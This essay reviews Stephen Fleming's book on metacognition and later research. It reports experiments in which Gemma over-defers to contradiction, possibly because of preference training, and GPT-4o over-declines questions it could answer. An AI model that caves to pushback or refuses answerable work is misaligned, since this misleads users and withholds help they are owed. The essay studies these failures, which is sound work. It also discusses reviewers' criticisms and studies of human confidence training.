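Here xᵢ is the model's raw score for an answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The researchers chose τ (tau) to make confidence match accuracy as closely as possible, which gave 3.3. If one answer's raw score is 3.3 higher than the other's, the uncorrected probability is 96 per cent and the corrected one 73 per cent. The correction does not change the order of the two answers. The model's good calibration therefore depended on the researchers' correction, but its sensitivity did not.

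Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1 per cent when the answer was visible. The visible answer contained no new information about the city, but it raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model.

Kumaran and colleagues also gave Gemma an easier task, choosing the even number from a pair. When they replaced its first answer with a wrong one, it corrected the answer in 74.5 per cent of trials, so it was not simply copying. They compare the bias to how people use their own choices as evidence in Fleming and Daw's model.

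Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. Bayes' rule gives

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so the model should stick with its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. A shift of that size would take the model in the example down to about 37 per cent, and it would switch. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only about 1.1 times as far as it should have. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. A user who tests a chatbot by contradicting it may therefore learn more about this deference than about whether the answer was right.

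#### From confidence to behaviour

A model could contain a confidence signal without using it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers gave it 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to answer, it got 63.7 per cent right. They then let it decline and told it that it was "better to be safe than sorry". It declined 56.6 per cent, answered 30.0 per cent correctly and got 13.4 per cent wrong. Its confidence in the earlier round predicted which questions it declined, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of difficulty or any other feature they measured.

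GPT-4o was not very good at choosing which questions to decline, however. It was right on 69 per cent of the questions it answered, but if its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would also have been right on about 60 per cent of those it declined. In the exam that Ana and Ben took, with a point off for each wrong answer, declining would have lowered its score from about 27 out of 100 to about 17. Part of the problem was that it was too cautious. It tended to answer only when its confidence was above about 77 per cent, and the instruction had encouraged caution.

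To test whether confidence causes a model to decline to answer, the researchers altered the internal activity of a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, during 500 other questions. The model declined 66.5 per cent of questions when they lowered its confidence the furthest they tried, and 7.0 per cent when they raised it. In a statistical analysis, they attributed about two-thirds of the effect to changes in confidence and a quarter to changes in how the model used that confidence.

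This is strong evidence that a pattern inside the model controls whether it answers. But the pattern may represent a readiness to answer as well as confidence, because the researchers selected the questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in declining.

How the models used their confidence also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers told Gemma to decline if its confidence fell below a stated level, it rarely declined. They tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

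#### Where a stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the chatbot's words. Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in categories such as "almost certain". A language model processes text in order, so at the line break just after the answer, it has not yet reached the request for a rating. Any assessment already present there must have formed without that request.

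The researchers found such an assessment. They copied the model's activity at the line break in a low-confidence question to the same point in a high-confidence one. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence, or swaps one token later, had no comparable effect.

They also traced how the model produced its spoken rating. When they blocked its access to the question and answer as it gave the rating, the rating changed in about 10 per cent of trials, no more than in a control condition. When they blocked its access to the line break instead, the rating changed in up to 21 per cent. The model was mostly retrieving an assessment it had already made, although the researchers think other mechanisms may contribute.

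The assessment also reflected more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Those probabilities explained 10.0 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38.0 per cent. Similar results in two other models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, suggest that the mechanism is not unique to Gemma.

This meets the test for monitoring internal states better than anything known about the machines of 2021, but the reports are not especially accurate. The stated confidence scored 0.71 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while a simple average of the token probabilities scored 0.75.

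A sceptic could also question whether the model is assessing itself. The researchers pasted its earlier answer into the prompt, which recreates the internal activity that produced the answer. The same would happen if a stranger had typed that answer there, so the model would make the same assessment. It may just be judging whether an answer fits a question, whoever wrote it. This objection matters less on Fleming's view, since he thinks people also use shared mechanisms to judge themselves and others. Kumaran and colleagues say their findings fit a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic that language models have some introspective awareness, but they leave open whether this mechanism is introspection in a stronger sense.

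#### The missing self-model

*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that models have some working metacognition but substantial gaps. Long chains of written reasoning can improve a model's answers while making it worse at judging them. Small models that learn from the reasoning of larger ones can also lose metacognitive sensitivity.

Training can narrow the gap. The survey describes improvements when developers reward a model for accurate metacognition, and even when they just tell it that its metacognition is good. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model that it has "perfect privileged access to your internal confidence". The experiments on Gemma do not support so strong a claim. A chatbot that describes its ability to introspect may be repeating what a developer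 told it, so its description is poor evidence of a self-model.

Better evidence would come from testing what a model can predict about itself over time. The experiments by Kumaran and his colleagues measured confidence in single answers. In the change-of-mind study, the researchers could measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of the measurement, which they could not do with a person. Someone who keeps getting latitudes wrong can conclude that she is bad at geography and look up the next one. The Gemma experiments do not test whether a model can form and use such a belief about itself.

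They also used models much less capable than the best of late 2026, partly because researchers can alter a model's internal activity only if they have access to it. The book's claim that machines lack an explicit self-model has therefore held up better than any claim that they cannot monitor themselves, but mainly because no one has directly tested whether machines have such a model.

### Consciousness is a separate question

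Fleming told UX Podcast in November 2022 that intelligence and consciousness are different, though he said many psychologists would have grouped them together fifty years earlier. He linked that older view to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a human's. Language models could essentially do this by 2022, yet people had not concluded that they were conscious. Fleming took this as a sign that being conscious and self-aware is "very different to running a lot of numbers" and producing a plausible answer.

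The remark is in tension with the claim that self-monitoring is computation. Fleming may have meant that language models run the wrong computations, in which case better engineering could supply what is missing. Or he may have meant that computation is not enough for experience, however well it reproduces self-monitoring. He said the next big task for AI and neuroscience was to find out what was missing and why, but that even if people found out, they should not necessarily try to build consciousness into machines.

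According to CIFAR, Fleming hypothesizes that metacognition and consciousness are closely linked, and he expresses this idea in computational terms, for example in the higher-order state space model. If the link holds for machines too, engineers trying only to improve self-monitoring might create conscious experience by accident. Otherwise, a chatbot could track its own errors perfectly without feeling anything.

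In a draft book, *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts optimists, who think people are close to creating conscious machines, with sceptics, who think those machines will only seem conscious. He reviews the leading theories of consciousness and the best-known arguments on each side and finds that none of them does much to settle the question. He thinks "we will not know in time", although the well-being of many people, and perhaps of AI systems, depends on the answer. Engineers can build Fleming's dashboard light without knowing whether a car feels doubt, because the driver only needs to know when the car is likely to be wrong.

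## How reviewers received the book, and whether their criticisms hold

Professional reviewers were more generous than David Wineberg, who reviewed the book on Goodreads a month before publication. He called the car's coloured dashboard the best of "a very short list" of practical ideas in the book.

In the journal *Science*, Christian Ruff praised the book's "admirably coherent narrative" and was convinced that research on self-awareness would help with many of society's problems. Ruff's one reservation was that Fleming leaves out how people monitor their emotions. In *Cognitive Neuropsychiatry*, Michael David recommended the book to both scientists and the general public and liked how it builds up concepts in layers. Basic Books quotes both reviews on its page for the book but omits Ruff's reservation.

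The publisher also quotes Joshua Rothman, who used the book in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay on rationality and wrote that a rational person must practise metacognition. *Behavioral Scientist* named it one of its ten notable books of 2021, and Five Books called it a must-read of that year. Five Books' *Books by Stephen Fleming* describes it as "scientific, philosophical, and practical", the same three adjectives that Basic Books uses.

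Some of the other praise comes from people connected to Fleming. The podcaster Sam Harris, who hosted Fleming in *The Limits of Self-Knowledge* (2021), called the book "very interesting". Cecilia Heyes, who had written *Knowing Ourselves Together* with Fleming, called it "a self-help manual and a work of scholarship".

Ordinary readers often disagreed with the first half of that description. Several on Goodreads warned that the book was not self-help, and one who got an early copy through NetGalley said it read like a textbook. Others found it clear and engaging. Of 349 ratings on Goodreads, about two-thirds were four or five stars and 6 per cent were one or two.

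### How much the science explains

The Mind Matters article *Neuroscientist* criticises the science itself, but it responds only to an excerpt in *Slate*. The Walter Bradley Center, which publishes the site, is committed to the view that humans are exceptional.

In the excerpt, Fleming reports that when volunteers in a brain scanner thought about themselves or remembered events, activity changed in two regions near the midline, one in the prefrontal cortex and one further back, in the parietal cortex. He then admits that scientists are "maddeningly far from a full understanding" of how this machinery works. Mind Matters treats the admission as a retreat, but the two statements are compatible, because it is easier to find where activity changes than to work out what that activity does.

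Mind Matters has a stronger point when it doubts how much brain scans can reveal, since some people function with half a brain or less. But Fleming's study of patients with prefrontal damage also supports his case. Mind Matters also suggests that the attempt to explain the mind through the brain may be near its limits, but the fact that the explanation is unfinished is weak evidence for that.

### Whether the ideas are useful

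Wineberg called metacognition "a science in search of a mission". Another Goodreads reader, Mitch Olson, complained that the book offered no tools or rules of thumb for everyday life. Fleming gives half the book to applications, so he evidently thinks metacognition has uses. Jung, also on Goodreads, describes several of these applications in a detailed summary, and some give more practical guidance than others.

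The advice on learning is the most concrete. Many students believe they learn best in a particular style, such as from pictures. According to the summary, there is no evidence that they do worse with other kinds of material, but they feel more confident with the kind they prefer. A student who picks a revision method because it makes her feel confident may therefore choose badly. Explaining the subject to someone else is a better check of understanding. People tend to think they understand how a light bulb works until they have to explain it aloud, and they spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

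Donte Booker was 18 when he appeared in court on sexual assault charges in February 1987. The victim confidently picked him out of a line-up, the jury believed her, and he was sentenced to 25 years. DNA evidence proved his innocence in 2005. The Innocence Project, which works to overturn wrongful convictions, estimates that mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 70 per cent of proven wrongful convictions in the United States. That figure covers only convictions already known to be wrong, so it doesn't measure how often confident witnesses are right. It does show that a witness's confidence is not enough to convict on, which is useful to a juror who has never met the witness and cannot know how well her confidence tracks her accuracy.

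The book's lesson for leaders is less comfortable. In one study, people watched videos of others making decisions and found those who chose quickly and confidently more appealing and trustworthy, even when their choices were clearly poor. According to the summary, leaders should bluff by showing confidence in public while listening to their doubts in private. This may work for the leader, but it deprives colleagues of information they need to judge the decision. It also encourages people to treat a confident manner as a sign of accuracy, the habit that misled Booker's jury.

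Wineberg's complaint is therefore too strong, since the book gives students practical advice and jurors a warning. But this guidance mostly helps people work around their poor self-knowledge, and Olson hoped for a way to improve it.

### More self-awareness does not mean more confidence

Wineberg also misunderstood what such an improvement would be. He wrote that higher self-awareness "is associated with higher confidence levels", which confuses sensitivity with bias. Ana and Ben, in the earlier example, were sure equally often, but only Ana's confidence tracked whether she was right. A witness like the one in Booker's case would have been less confident if she had judged her memory more accurately.

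The mistake is easy to make, because in the best-known attempt to train metacognition the two rose together.

### Can people train their metacognition?

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tested whether feedback could make people's confidence more informative. Fleming was the senior member of the team. They analysed data from 61 participants recruited online, who each completed ten sessions over one to five weeks. In the main task, participants chose which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. A staircase procedure adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone at about 75 per cent correct.

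The first and last sessions were tests without feedback. In the eight training sessions between them, participants made 2,160 choices and received points after every 27. The 32 people in the control group earned points for coping with fainter differences in brightness. The other 29 earned them for the quality of their confidence ratings, according to this rule:

p = (c − 1) / 3

score = 1 − (a − p)²

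Here c is the confidence rating, p is the chance of being right that the rating stands for, and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A rating of 4 therefore scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a rating of 1 scores the reverse.

After training, the group that received feedback on their confidence scored better by this rule, and the control group scored slightly worse. The improvement carried over to images they had not trained on and to a memory task. People who started with the lowest scores gained the most.

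A better score does not have to mean better self-knowledge, though. Suppose someone is right 75 per cent of the time and has no idea which of her answers are wrong. She averages 0.64 if she always rates her confidence 2 and 0.81 if she always rates it 3, though she knows no more about herself in the second case. The trained group's confidence did rise sharply in the first training session.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore also calculated metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. It rose in the trained group but not in the control group, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.011). They simulated what would happen if people simply became more confident, and found that efficiency should then fall. This was their main reason for thinking the training had worked. They could not tell from their data whether the gain in efficiency extended to memory.

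#### The re-examination

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the original data and found that the improvement came too early to be a training effect. Efficiency jumped between the first test and the first training session. From then until the end of the experiment, the trained group did not improve significantly more than the controls. The trained group's confidence also jumped between the last five trials of the first test and the first five trials of training, before anyone could have learned much from feedback.

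Two other things had changed at that point. Participants could now earn points, and earlier research had found that the prospect of a reward raises confidence whether or not people are right. The ratings had also changed meaning. In the first test, 1 meant only "very low confidence", so people would naturally use it for a guess, which has a 50 per cent chance of being right. During training, the trained group learned that 1 meant certainly wrong. Under the scoring rule, a guess rated 1 earns 0.5 on average, while a guess rated 2 or 3 earns 0.72, so participants who understood the instructions had good reason to raise their ratings at once.

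Rouy and colleagues argue that, contrary to the earlier simulations, this could also raise efficiency. People who use only the top two ratings have fewer boundaries to keep steady than people who use all four, and steadier ratings look more informative.

Rouy and colleagues then ran the experiment again without these two changes. Participants earned points in all ten sessions, and a rating of 1 always meant a 50 per cent chance. The researchers had preregistered a rule to stop once the evidence favoured one side by at least five to one, and they reached that point at the first check, with 18 participants. Compared with the original control group, the new group showed no gain from training. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one.

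This is a small experiment, and Rouy and colleagues call the evidence moderate. They took their control group from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to groups. They also acknowledge that their participants may have hit a ceiling early. This is more of a concern with the new design because participants received detailed instructions and feedback from the first session, so those who learned quickly could have improved before there was a baseline.

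Even so, the 2019 result no longer provides good evidence that practice with feedback improves sensitivity, meaning how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. Rouy and colleagues knew of no recent feedback method that had done this, though they cite a study in which two weeks of meditation training improved people's judgements of their own memory. They also cite a study by Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev in which feedback reduced bias but left sensitivity unchanged. Feedback may therefore help someone who is generally overconfident without showing her which answers to doubt.

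The claim that training on one task helps with others needs particular caution. According to *Metacognition: ideas and insights from neuro- and educational sciences* (2021), most meta-analyses of training for related skills, such as working memory, found only weak and short-lived effects on people's control of their thinking.

### School grades and missing effect sizes

A Goodreads reader named Max, who was writing a thesis on metacognition, wished that Fleming had reported effect sizes more often, for example when stating that "illusory boosts" to people's belief in their abilities make them perform better and persist for longer. Max was also suspicious of an experiment in which pupils gave advice to others and then got better grades themselves, because in education one can always find a study to support a favourite idea. In the passage Max quotes, Fleming says the exercise had "meaningful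 effects on school grades" and credits "virtuous interactions between teaching, self-awareness, and performance".

*A large-scale field experiment shows giving advice improves academic outcomes* (Eskreis-Winkler, Milkman and colleagues, 2019) describes the experiment. The activity took eight minutes on average, according to the education magazine Kappan, and cost little per pupil. At the end of the school quarter, pupils who had given advice had higher grades than a control group in mathematics and in a subject they had chosen to improve in. The effect was middling to fairly large for such research (between the 50th and 70th percentiles). After another quarter it had shrunk and was only marginally significant in mathematics.

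"Meaningful" is a fair word for an effect of that size from eight minutes' work, but the passage omits that the effect later faded. Max's suspicion about cherry-picking is weaker here than for most single studies, because the researchers ran a large experiment and registered their plans in advance.

A bigger problem is what Fleming takes the study to show. Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues present it as a study of motivation, asking whether struggling people might gain more from giving motivational advice than from receiving it. We cannot tell from higher grades whether the pupils had become better judges of what they knew. They may just have felt more capable and worked harder, as Fleming's own statement about illusory boosts would suggest. That would be a benefit of a more favourable bias, even an inaccurate one, and the book's argument about schools also needs evidence on sensitivity.

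### Machines, control and emotion

Max also found the chapter on artificial intelligence "a bit shallow", with little beyond the ideas that machines should report their confidence and that people might merge with them. Another reader, a data scientist, called much of the chapter wrong without saying what the errors were, and objected that it ignores most explainability algorithms, which try to show why a model gave a particular answer. Leaving out these algorithms matters because Fleming hopes people will keep their own judgement when they use machines, though explaining an answer does not guarantee that it is right. Max's criticism was reasonable in 2021. Later experiments on language models, some by Fleming, have given the subject much more substance than the chapter could.

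Max traced the weakness to a wider neglect of control. Researchers often divide metacognition into monitoring, such as noticing that an answer may be wrong, and control, such as deciding to think again. Fleming's research is mostly about monitoring. Max would have liked him to discuss Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who gives control a much more central role. Max was also surprised that the book never mentions dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The omission is odd, since the publisher compares the book to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

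The book covers control to some extent. The student who realises she does not know enough goes back to her notes, and the driver takes the wheel when the dashboard changes colour. But in these examples, good monitoring leads to the right action almost by itself. People often know they should revise and still don't, and an account of confidence alone does not explain why.

Ruff's reservation about emotion is also fair by the book's own standard. In a passage quoted in a NetGalley review, Fleming defines metacognition as the mind's ability to know things about itself, including how it "thinks, and feels". He has discussed emotion elsewhere, using the example of a speaker who mistakes excitement for anxiety. But emotion is hard to study with his methods because a researcher has no right answer to check a feeling against.
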